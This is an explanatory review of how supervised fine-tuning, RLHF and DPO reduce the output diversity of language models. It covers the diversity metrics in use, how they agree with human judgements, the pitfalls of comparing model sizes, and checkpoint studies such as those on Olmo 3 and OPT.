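# Loss of Output Diversity in Preference-Tuned Language Models Across Model Sizes

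## What output diversity is and how it is measured

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. The answers can differ because each is generated by random sampling. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

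Developers turn these text predictors into assistants by training them further, partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. The assistants follow instructions far better than the raw predictors, but their answers to the same prompt vary less. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, drew ten answers to each of 1,100 open-ended prompts from 20 assistants, and models such as GPT-4o averaged fewer than three distinct answers per prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared an open model before and after the further training. The average distance in meaning between 16 answers to one prompt fell from 0.32 to about 0.12, where 0 means all 16 have the same meaning.

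Evidence on how model size affects output diversity is mixed. In the NoveltyBench data, larger assistants often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones of the same family. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found more variety in larger models when worthless answers were excluded. These results need not conflict, because the two studies counted different things.

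### Base models, aligned models and sampling

A base model is trained only to predict text. If the prompt is a question, the model may answer it or continue with more questions, because both kinds of continuation occur in its training data. An aligned model is a base model that has gone through post-training, which usually has two parts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model is still trained to predict the next word, now on example prompts with good answers that people or other models wrote. Preference tuning follows, using comparisons in which an annotator sees two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most versions add a KL penalty, a term that discourages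 the model from moving away from a reference model, typically the one produced by SFT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Some recent recipes add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied went through SFT, DPO and then such a round.

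Model size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The open models in this literature range from about 500 million to 405 billion (405B) parameters. Developers often release a model family in several sizes, such as Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B.

Diversity also depends on a setting outside the model. The network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the sampling program converts the scores into probabilities with a temperature $\tau$:

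$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature moves probability towards the most likely tokens, and near zero the program picks the most likely one every time. Many studies also use top-p sampling, in which the program draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$.

### Repeated answers and different prompts, wording and meaning

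Per-input diversity is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ. Across-input diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ, with one answer per prompt. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, take the distinction from earlier work by Robert Kirk and colleagues. Neither measure can replace the other, because a model that returned one fixed recipe for each dish would have no per-input diversity but could still have high across-input diversity. Guo and colleagues measured across-input diversity, with 10,000 inputs per task, because they wanted to study general patterns of language use. Karouzos and colleagues measured per-input diversity.

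Answers can also differ in form, meaning how they are worded, or in content, meaning what they say. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) give the example of someone who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. Five replies can share almost no words and still all amount to "nothing much", so a high score for diversity of wording is poor evidence of diversity in meaning. Tevet and Berant also point out that it is almost impossible to change the content without changing the form.

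Researchers divide diversity of form into lexical diversity (variety of words) and structural diversity (variety of grammar or program structure). Semantic diversity is variety of meaning.

### Measures of wording and structure

The oldest lexical measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n pools the answers and divides:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

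Ten copies of one sentence of five different words give 5 different words out of 50, so distinct-1 is 0.1. The measure has a well-known fault. Any text reuses common words as it goes on, so the ratio falls with length even when the writer has lost no variety. Guo and colleagues get round this by drawing a fixed sample of 40,000 n-grams from every model's output. Karouzos and colleagues use expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which replaces the total in the denominator with the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce. With $U$ different n-grams among $T$ in all, and a vocabulary of $V$ items,

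$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the EAD correction is large only for pools of tens of thousands of n-grams. The denominator is about 990 when $T$ is 1,000 and about 4,760 when $T$ is 5,000, so EAD differs from plain distinct-n by one and five per cent respectively. The correction also assumes that every item is equally likely, which is far from true of language.

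The choice of $n$ matters too, and papers differ on it. Guo and colleagues average over runs of one to three words, Karouzos and colleagues over one to five, and Shypula and colleagues use only runs of four. Two texts rarely share many four-word runs, and every model in the creative-writing experiments of Shypula and colleagues scored between 96 and 100 out of 100, which leaves little room to tell models apart.

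For structure, a parser first turns each sentence into a tree that records which word depends on which. Guo and colleagues label the nodes with parts of speech, compare the trees with the Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel (a method that matches trees by the neighbourhoods of their nodes), and average the resulting distance over all pairs of sentences:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j} WL(s_i,s_j)$$

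Programs parse into trees as well. Karouzos and colleagues collect all subtrees up to height four from each program, with repeats, and call the collection $S_i$. The distance between two programs is then

$$D_{\text{AST}} = 1-\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}$$

If two programs have ten subtrees each and share six, the union holds fourteen and the distance is $1-6/14$, or 0.57. Shypula and colleagues use a related measure, the ratio of unique to total subtrees. They first standardize variable names so that renaming variables does not create a new structure.

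### Measures of meaning

Most semantic measures start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Sentence-BERT is the usual network. If $\mathbf e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, scaled to length one, then the dot product $\mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf e_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the mean pairwise cosine distance of $K$ answers is

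$$D = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf e_j\right)$$

This is an example of a general method from Tevet and Berant, who turn any similarity score for two sentences into a diversity score by averaging it over all pairs and reversing the sign. Guo and colleagues halve the distance to keep it between 0 and 1, so 0.15 in their paper corresponds to 0.30 on the scale of Karouzos and colleagues.

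Lexical and semantic scores can move in opposite directions for the same answers. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD more than tripled, from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each story. N-gram scores pool all the text, so a base model that repeats a phrase within one story lowers the score just as similar stories would. Cosine distance compares whole answers, so it doesn't mix repetition within a story with similarity between stories.

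A different approach uses natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over both orders of the pair to get $s_{ij}$, and compute

$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

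A score of 0 means the answers all entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on average, and values above 1 mean contradictions outweigh entailments. On the story prompts, the score fell only slightly, from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in the reasoning model and 1.02 in the instruction model. Very similar stories can still contradict each other in their details. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether contradictory answers on contested topics reflected several points of view or just incoherence. The classifiers were also trained on single sentences, so researchers have to compare longer answers one sentence at a time, pairing sentences by position.

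Counting is simpler, provided that someone can decide when two answers are the same. Zhang and colleagues call two answers functionally equivalent when a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other. A story retold with new character names is the same story by that test. They sort answers into classes with a classifier that they trained for the purpose, and write $c_i$ for the class of answer $i$. Their measure is the number of classes among $k$ samples:

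$$\text{distinct}_k = |\{c_i : i = 1,\dots,k\}|$$

The count ignores how often each class turns up. Semantic entropy, which Guo and colleagues list among the newer measures, takes that into account. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into class $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

If eight of ten answers mean the same thing and the other two each have a meaning of their own, the number of distinct classes is 3. The entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.64$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising $e$ to that power gives an effective number of classes of 1.9, which means the answers are about as varied as if they were split evenly among 1.9 classes. A user who asked twice would usually get the same answer both times, so 1.9 describes the experience of using such a model better than 3 does.

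The Vendi score carries the same idea over to cases without sharp classes. It starts from the table of cosine similarities between all $K$ answers, divides it by $K$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which behave like the shares of separate themes:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 when all $K$ answers are identical and $K$ when all are unrelated. For the split of 8, 1 and 1, with identical embeddings inside a class and unrelated ones between classes, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is again 1.9. A variant has an adjustable order $q$ that sets the weight of rare answers. Here, order 0.5 gives 2.3, and infinite order, where only the most common class matters, gives 1.25. Because the score uses the same embeddings as the cosine distance, Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

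Which of two models is the more varied can depend on the measure alone. Under the same assumption about embeddings, three possible splits of ten answers come out as follows:

| Split of ten answers | Distinct classes | Entropy (nats) | Effective classes | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| 6, 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 0.73 |

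By count, the first split beats the second. Entropy and pairwise distance reverse the order.

### How well the measures agree with people

Tevet and Berant built two tests for diversity measures. In the first, they generated sets of ten answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and checked how closely each measure followed the temperature. The three tasks were ending a story, replying to a comment and completing a three-word prompt. Distinct-n followed temperature most closely, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the surface of the text, which n-gram counts detect better than readers do.

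The second test isolates diversity of content. Crowdworkers wrote five answers to a prompt, making them as different as possible, then chose one answer and rephrased it five times. A good measure should score the first set above the second. The correlation between score and type of set was only 0.33 to 0.57 for distinct-n, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for the Sentence-BERT distance and 0.63 to 0.85 for other people's ratings. With the best possible cut-off, the human ratings classified 81 to 95 per cent of sets correctly, Sentence-BERT 79 to 90 per cent and distinct-n 67 to 77 per cent. On this test, embeddings therefore come fairly close to human ratings, unlike distinct-n. But the sets were short and written by people, and Shypula and colleagues note that nobody had established whether embedding measures also work on text from models of widely varying ability.

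Human ratings of diversity are also imperfect. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that raters marked varied but badly written sets of answers as less diverse, so the researchers had to tell them explicitly to ignore quality. Raters also struggled to rate sets of more than ten answers.

Later checks mostly support measuring meaning rather than wording. Before training their own classifier, Zhang and colleagues tried the overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE and the embedding score BERTScore, and found that all three diverged from human judgements of whether two answers were equivalent. The BERTScore result shows that embedding measures can also be unreliable.

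Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared twelve diversity measures with GPT-4o's judgements of sets of four sentences, each of which had to use the same few given words. Models of this kind are unreliable when asked directly which of two sets is more diverse. In a preliminary trial, GPT-4o picked the second set 87 per cent of the time, regardless of which set came second. The researchers therefore had it score each set from 1 to 5 five times, and compared the averages. On their main dataset, CommonGen, the Vendi score with embeddings agreed with GPT-4o on 72 to 81 per cent of pairs, depending on the order of the Vendi score and the model that wrote the sentences. Self-BLEU, which measures n-gram overlap between answers, agreed on 48 to 53 per cent, no better than chance.

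Much of that gap comes from deliberately bad text. Half of the design consisted of nonsense sentences and sentences with shuffled words, which score as highly diverse on n-gram measures. On well-formed sentences alone, self-BLEU over three-word runs agreed with GPT-4o 67 to 74 per cent of the time. On a second dataset, where the model had to explain why a statement makes no sense, both kinds of measure scored about 77 per cent.

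The human evidence for GPT-4o as a judge is more limited. Five trained annotators compared 70 pairs of sets, and GPT-4o agreed with them 80.6 per cent of the time on average, so a measure's agreement with GPT-4o is only an approximate guide to its agreement with people. All 70 pairs were of high quality, so this check did not cover the nonsense sets, where the measures disagreed most. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

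Zhang and colleagues also found that, on average, bad text scored higher than good text on all twelve diversity measures, including the embedding measures. This affects any comparison with base models, because they produce more bad text. Shypula and colleagues saw the same effect in programming tasks. Measured by embedding distance, the Llama 3.1 base model was the most diverse of the three models they plotted, although very few of its programs ran. Unless a study accounts for quality, part of the diversity it measures as lost to alignment will be noise.

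### Three questions about size

"Do larger models keep more of their diversity?" can mean several things. Suppose a small model averages 8 distinct answers out of ten before alignment and 6 afterwards, while a large one goes from 9 to 6.5.

| | Base | Aligned | Diversity gap | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Large model | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 28% |

The diversity gap is the base model's diversity minus the aligned model's, on the same measure and at the same size. The relative loss is that gap divided by the base model's diversity. The large aligned model is more diverse than the small one, at 6.5 versus 6, but it lost more diversity in both absolute and relative terms. A user choosing between two assistants cares about how diverse the aligned models are, while a researcher who wants to know what preference tuning does at scale needs to know how much diversity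 was lost.

The opposite pattern is just as possible. If the small model again goes from 8 to 6 and the large one goes from 6 to 4.5, each loses a quarter of its diversity. A survey of the two aligned models would still find inverse scaling, meaning that diversity falls as size grows, but the cause would be the difference between the base models. Measurements of released assistants alone, however many, cannot distinguish this case from one in which alignment reduces diversity more in large models.

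Effective diversity counts only outputs that meet a quality threshold set by the researcher. In the first example, if half of the small aligned model's 6 distinct answers pass and four fifths of the large one's 6.5 do, their effective counts are 3 and 5.2, and the gap between them grows from 0.5 to 2.2. If only a quarter of the small base model's 8 answers pass, alignment raises that model's effective diversity from 2 to 3 while lowering its raw diversity from 8 to 6.

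Even relative losses are not directly comparable between papers that use different metrics. Averaged over the 15 tasks of Karouzos and colleagues, cosine distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12, a loss of about 62 per cent. The Vendi score of the same answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, a loss of 47 per cent. Much of the difference arises because the lowest possible Vendi score is 1, not 0. If 1 is subtracted from each score, the fall is from 2.4 to 0.8, or 67 per cent.

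### What can distort a comparison of sizes

Answer length is the most familiar problem. If large models write longer answers than small ones, or if alignment lengthens answers more at one size than at another, differences in distinct-n will partly reflect length. Karouzos and colleagues report that output length does not explain the ordering of their models, but they tested only 7B models, so their check does not rule out a length effect in comparisons across sizes.

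Temperature is harder to deal with because the same setting can affect two models differently. For example, a base model might give three possible one-word answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and its aligned version might give them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the effective numbers of options are 3.0 and 1.9, a relative loss of 36 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which reduces the effective numbers to 2.9 and 1.2. The loss is now 59 per cent, although the models themselves are unchanged. Low temperatures exaggerate the difference between a peaked distribution and a flat one, so if large aligned models are more sharply peaked than small ones, the size effect will be larger in a study at temperature 0.6 than in one at 1.

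Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for their base model is 1.0. Using the same settings for every model is right for studying how training changed the weights, but recommended settings are better for studying what users get. NoveltyBench sampled at temperature 1 and describes this as the best case for diversity, since most commercial services default to a lower temperature.

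The number of samples affects some diversity measures but hardly affects others. Shypula and colleagues show that if a model can express only finitely many meanings, the share of unique answers falls towards zero as the sample grows, because the number of distinct meanings stops rising while the number of answers keeps growing. The mean pairwise distance settles at a constant, the probability that two random answers differ. For example, if a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, ten samples contain 2.3 distinct answers on average, a share of 23 per cent, while fifty samples contain almost exactly 3, a share of 6 per cent. The expected pairwise distance is 0.34 in both cases. The NoveltyBench study drew 10 answers per prompt, Karouzos and colleagues 16, and Shypula and colleagues 32 in their programming experiments, so counts from the three are not comparable. The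 same problem arises within a single study when researchers discard bad answers first, because this leaves weak models with fewer answers than strong ones.

Low-quality output from small base models can exaggerate how much diversity they lose in alignment. When Shypula and colleagues asked for stories without giving examples, their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the 8B Llama 3.1 base model an average quality score of 32 out of 100 and the 70B base model 56. It also rated the 8B stories as more different from each other, at 70 against 60. If some of that extra difference comes from incoherence, the 8B base model's diversity score is too high, and so is its measured loss of diversity after alignment.

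The prompt may also differ between the models being compared. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so researchers often show it a few worked examples first, while an assistant can take the bare request. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, Shypula and colleagues ran every model with three templates, which were a bare request (zero-shot), a request with two examples (two-shot), and a request with two examples and step-by-step reasoning. Their raw scores for story writing can be used to calculate the relative loss of diversity from the Llama 3.1 base models to Meta's own aligned versions, at two sizes and under each template. These scores are the judge's ratings of how different the stories were, without weighting for quality.

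| Prompt template | 8B: base to aligned | 8B relative loss | 70B: base to aligned | 70B relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.7 to 47.9 | 31% | 59.9 to 29.1 | 51% |
| Two-shot | 71.1 to 51.8 | 27% | 67.8 to 50.0 | 26% |
| Two-shot with reasoning | 74.3 to 53.2 | 28% | 69.2 to 52.7 | 24% |

When the prompt contained only the request, the 70B model lost far more of its variety than the 8B model. With examples in the prompt the two lost about the same, and with reasoning added the 8B model lost slightly more. One model family and 100 story prompts are too few to show which pattern is typical. Adding the two examples increased variety but lowered the 70B aligned model's quality score from 69 to 36. A researcher could reasonably give the base models two examples and the aligned models none, and would then compute losses of 33 per cent at 8B and 57 per cent at 70B from these same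 scores.

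## Experiments that follow one model through its training stages

In 2022, a pseudonymous forum writer called janus described how a fine-tuned model can return nearly the same answer every time, which became known as mode collapse. Janus suspected that RLHF was responsible. One commenter argued in reply that RLHF was no more to blame than other kinds of fine-tuning. The cause was hard to identify partly because people were confused about which of OpenAI's models had been through RLHF.

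Researchers can separate the effect of training from the effect of model size by starting from one base model, saving a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and measuring the output diversity of every checkpoint. Because the size stays fixed, any change in diversity comes from the training.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned it on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and used it to train the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

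Per-input diversity was much lower after RLHF than after SFT alone, on both EAD and cosine distance. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference. Across-input diversity also fell, but by much less.

The reward model alone does not explain why across-input diversity fell after reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries of a post and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Although this method uses the same kind of score as reinforcement learning, the selected summaries of different posts were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries on EAD and cosine distance.

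Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1 and found that stronger penalties lowered diversity and generally made the summaries worse. One might expect a stronger penalty to protect diversity, since it holds the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model.

RLHF did improve the summaries. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the RLHF model's summaries above the human-written ones more often than it did the SFT model's. But the diversity results cover only this task. In early tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that the diversity measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. They also didn't compare the RLHF model with the base model, so their results don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

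### Stories from different prompts

Guo and colleagues followed OLMo through its training and measured across-input diversity in its stories. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from pretraining as well as post-training. Lexical diversity began very high because the model produced nearly random words early in pretraining. It dropped sharply by the first checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, and then rose for the rest of pretraining. Semantic diversity rose early and levelled off. Structural diversity fell early and then stayed within a narrow range.

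Post-training consisted of SFT on the Tulu v2 dataset followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. SFT hardly changed any of the three kinds of diversity. DPO lowered structural diversity and raised lexical diversity. Guo and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models of roughly 7B parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Gemma, Qwen and Falcon families. The tuned versions used a wider vocabulary but varied less in grammar and meaning, especially grammar.

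Guo and colleagues note that these results differ from those of Kirk and colleagues and suggest that the choice of task explains the difference. The kind of diversity measured probably matters too, since a training stage can remove much of the per-input diversity while leaving across-input diversity nearly constant. Kirk and colleagues' summaries showed this pattern, with a large per-input loss and a small across-input one.

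Some of the sameness in model writing may also predate post-training. Guo and colleagues compared sentence structures in stories by people and by the six tuned models. Over 99 per cent of the models' structures fell within the human range, but the models covered only 35 to 75 per cent of the human structures, depending on the model family. As a possible cause, Guo and colleagues cite evidence that models memorize sentence templates during pretraining and that later stages rarely overwrite them. Less than 0.3 per cent of OLMo's pretraining text came from Project Gutenberg books, one of its few sources that resemble fiction. If a base model and its aligned version share a lack of variety, comparing them will not reveal it.

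### Three training paths from one base model

Studies have attributed the loss to different training stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Laura O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, traced it to the reward step in creative tasks. Max Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing. Xingyu Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, attributed the loss to SFT in reasoning tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method and looked for a model that had been through the same stages with different data.

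They found one in Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. Its developers released checkpoints from several training paths that all start from one 7B base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. The checkpoints belong to three paths:

- Think is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers followed, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
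- Instruct answers directly. Its developers took the Think model as it stood after SFT, fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then applied DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero is a group of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

The researchers deleted the written reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows the change in mean cosine distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

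| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's 38-point loss is measured from the base model, but its SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62 points. The second round of SFT therefore raised diversity by 24 points. It is unknown how much diversity the Instruct data would have removed if SFT had started from the base model.

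DPO is the only stage in the table that trains on preferences, since the reinforcement learning rewarded checkable results. It removed 4 of the remaining 38 points in the Think path, about a tenth, and 23 of 62 in the Instruct path, more than a third. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to SFT. If a model's answers are already nearly alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are both close to what it would have written, so training on the pair changes little. But the two paths also used different DPO data. The Instruct pairs included longer conversations and preferences judged by GPT models. Separating the two explanations would require applying the same DPO data to both SFT checkpoints.

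The explanation for the large SFT loss in Think has a similar problem. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to Think's two teachers, whose answers cover only a small part of what a model could say, and advise developers who value diversity to use more sources. The recovery in Instruct fits this explanation, but the two SFT datasets also differ in format and content. Think's was used on a base model, while Instruct's was used on a model that had already lost most of its diversity.

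The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think: SFT / DPO / RL | Instruct: SFT / DPO / RL |
|---|---|---|
| Story writing (WritingPrompts) | −56 / −6 / −1 | −49 / −9 / −4 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 / −3 / +1 | −65 / −11 / −1 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 / −6 / +6 | −37 / −44 / 0 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 / −8 / +6 | −9 / −63 / −3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 / −6 / 0 | −39 / +21 / −37 |

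In story writing, SFT accounts for most of the loss on both paths, which does not match earlier reports that attributed the loss to DPO or the reward step. In news summaries and program prediction, the Instruct model lost more at DPO. In school mathematics, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37 points, probably because a reward for correct answers favours whichever solution method already works best.

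Karouzos and colleagues also say their SFT result challenges Guo and colleagues' finding that SFT has little effect. The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues used different data and measured diversity across inputs, which can hide a loss of diversity among responses to the same input.

### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's diversity, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's answers. Most of these models had also changed very little. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's about half the time, as expected if there were no difference, but chose Think's and Instruct's over the base model's 97 per cent of the time.

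The RL-Zero model that trained longest on programming provides a stronger test. It solved 66.5 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, at the first attempt, up from 1.6 per cent for the base model. The average distance between its programs rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. Among correct programs alone, the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model. This comparison is rough because the base model solved so few problems, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can make correct programs more alike even when the average distance between all programs does not shrink.

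None of the RL-Zero models were trained on human preferences, so they cannot show how RLHF would affect a base model without SFT.

### Reasoning and wording

Think models might give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning block, which forces a direct answer. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss comes from the trained weights rather than the answer format.

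Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Removing reasoning raised the final Think model's average distance from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. But the summaries also became much worse. On the news articles, a judge model preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 50 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent, so much of the regained variety may come from poor summaries. On contested questions, the distance rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, while the base model's was 0.41.

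Wording also grew more varied while meaning narrowed on tasks other than story writing. EAD was higher in the final Think and Instruct models than in the base model on 10 of the 15 tasks, and most of the rise came with SFT. On contested questions, EAD rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think and 0.70 in Instruct, while cosine distance fell by more than three quarters. On the other five tasks, which were XSum news summaries, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming tasks, wording and meaning both narrowed. Guo and colleagues, using a different measure and different prompts, also found richer vocabulary and less varied meaning in tuned models.

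This combination makes the loss hard to notice in a single answer. A reply from the aligned model uses richer language than the base model's, and users have to ask again to see that the next reply makes the same points.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Some of the variety that training removes consists of errors. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. If diversity falls across all answers but not among the correct ones, the loss came from removing errors; if it falls in both, the model's correct answers have also become less varied.

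Their scores give the following relative losses between the base model and the final Instruct model:

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55% | 45% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 61% | 52% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 49% | 40% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 56% | 53% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 76% | 70% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 77% | 26% |

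On five of the six tasks, most of the relative loss of diversity remains when only correct answers are counted. HumanEval is the exception, but the evidence there is limited because the base model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. That leaves at most 23 problems on which to measure the diversity of its correct programs.

Karouzos and colleagues express the same split as the share of the absolute fall in diversity that remains when only correct answers are counted. They report 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for MBPP and under 10 per cent for HumanEval. Their published average scores give a higher share for MBPP, about 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the fall on that task comes from removing errors and how much from real narrowing.

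Correct programs also became more similar in structure on MBPP, where the average distance between their syntax trees fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, the distance changed little, from 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct to 0.53 in Think.

The base model had little variety to lose on such problems. By the Vendi score, its correct answers to school mathematics problems amounted to 1.7 distinct answers on average, compared with 1.3 for Think. Such small differences can still affect performance. Majority voting, a common way to use repeated samples, takes the most frequent of the 16 answers. It raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56 to 80 per cent, but Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer test compares models of equal accuracy. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think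 model without its reasoning both solved about 49 per cent of problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among correct answers and gained about 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

This method cannot separate good answers from poor ones for stories and contested questions, because these have no answer key. The base model's stories were the most varied, but the judge model rated them far lower. It is therefore still unclear how much of the 63 per cent of variety lost in story writing was worth keeping.

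### What a single size leaves open

The experiments show that preference tuning can remove a good deal of diversity after SFT, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' summaries and on the Instruct path, but not that it is always the main cause of the loss. SFT on narrow data removed far more diversity from Olmo 3 than DPO did, and left little for DPO to remove. Because SFT always comes before DPO, a small loss at DPO may only mean that SFT had already removed the diversity that DPO would have removed.

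This complicates comparisons between model sizes. If a developer used different SFT data for its small and large models, the large one could lose more diversity for reasons unrelated to its size. Even a perfect account of one 7B model can't show how the loss changes with size, since a loss of 62 per cent at 7B is compatible with a loss of either 40 or 80 per cent at 70B.

In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues repeated their summarization experiment with OPT, an older family of base models, at five other sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. At each size they trained models on three subsets of the Reddit data and averaged the results. The table shows the mean cosine distance after SFT and after RLHF. The losses in diversity are relative to the SFT model because Kirk and colleagues did not report the diversity of the base models.

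| Size | Per-input: SFT to RLHF | Loss | Across-input: SFT to RLHF | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.50 to 0.15 | 70% | 0.73 to 0.63 | 14% |
| 350M | 0.46 to 0.12 | 74% | 0.73 to 0.71 | 3% |
| 1.3B | 0.48 to 0.15 | 69% | 0.73 to 0.68 | 7% |
| 2.7B | 0.45 to 0.13 | 71% | 0.74 to 0.70 | 5% |
| 6.7B | 0.45 to 0.06 | 87% | 0.73 to 0.73 | 0% |

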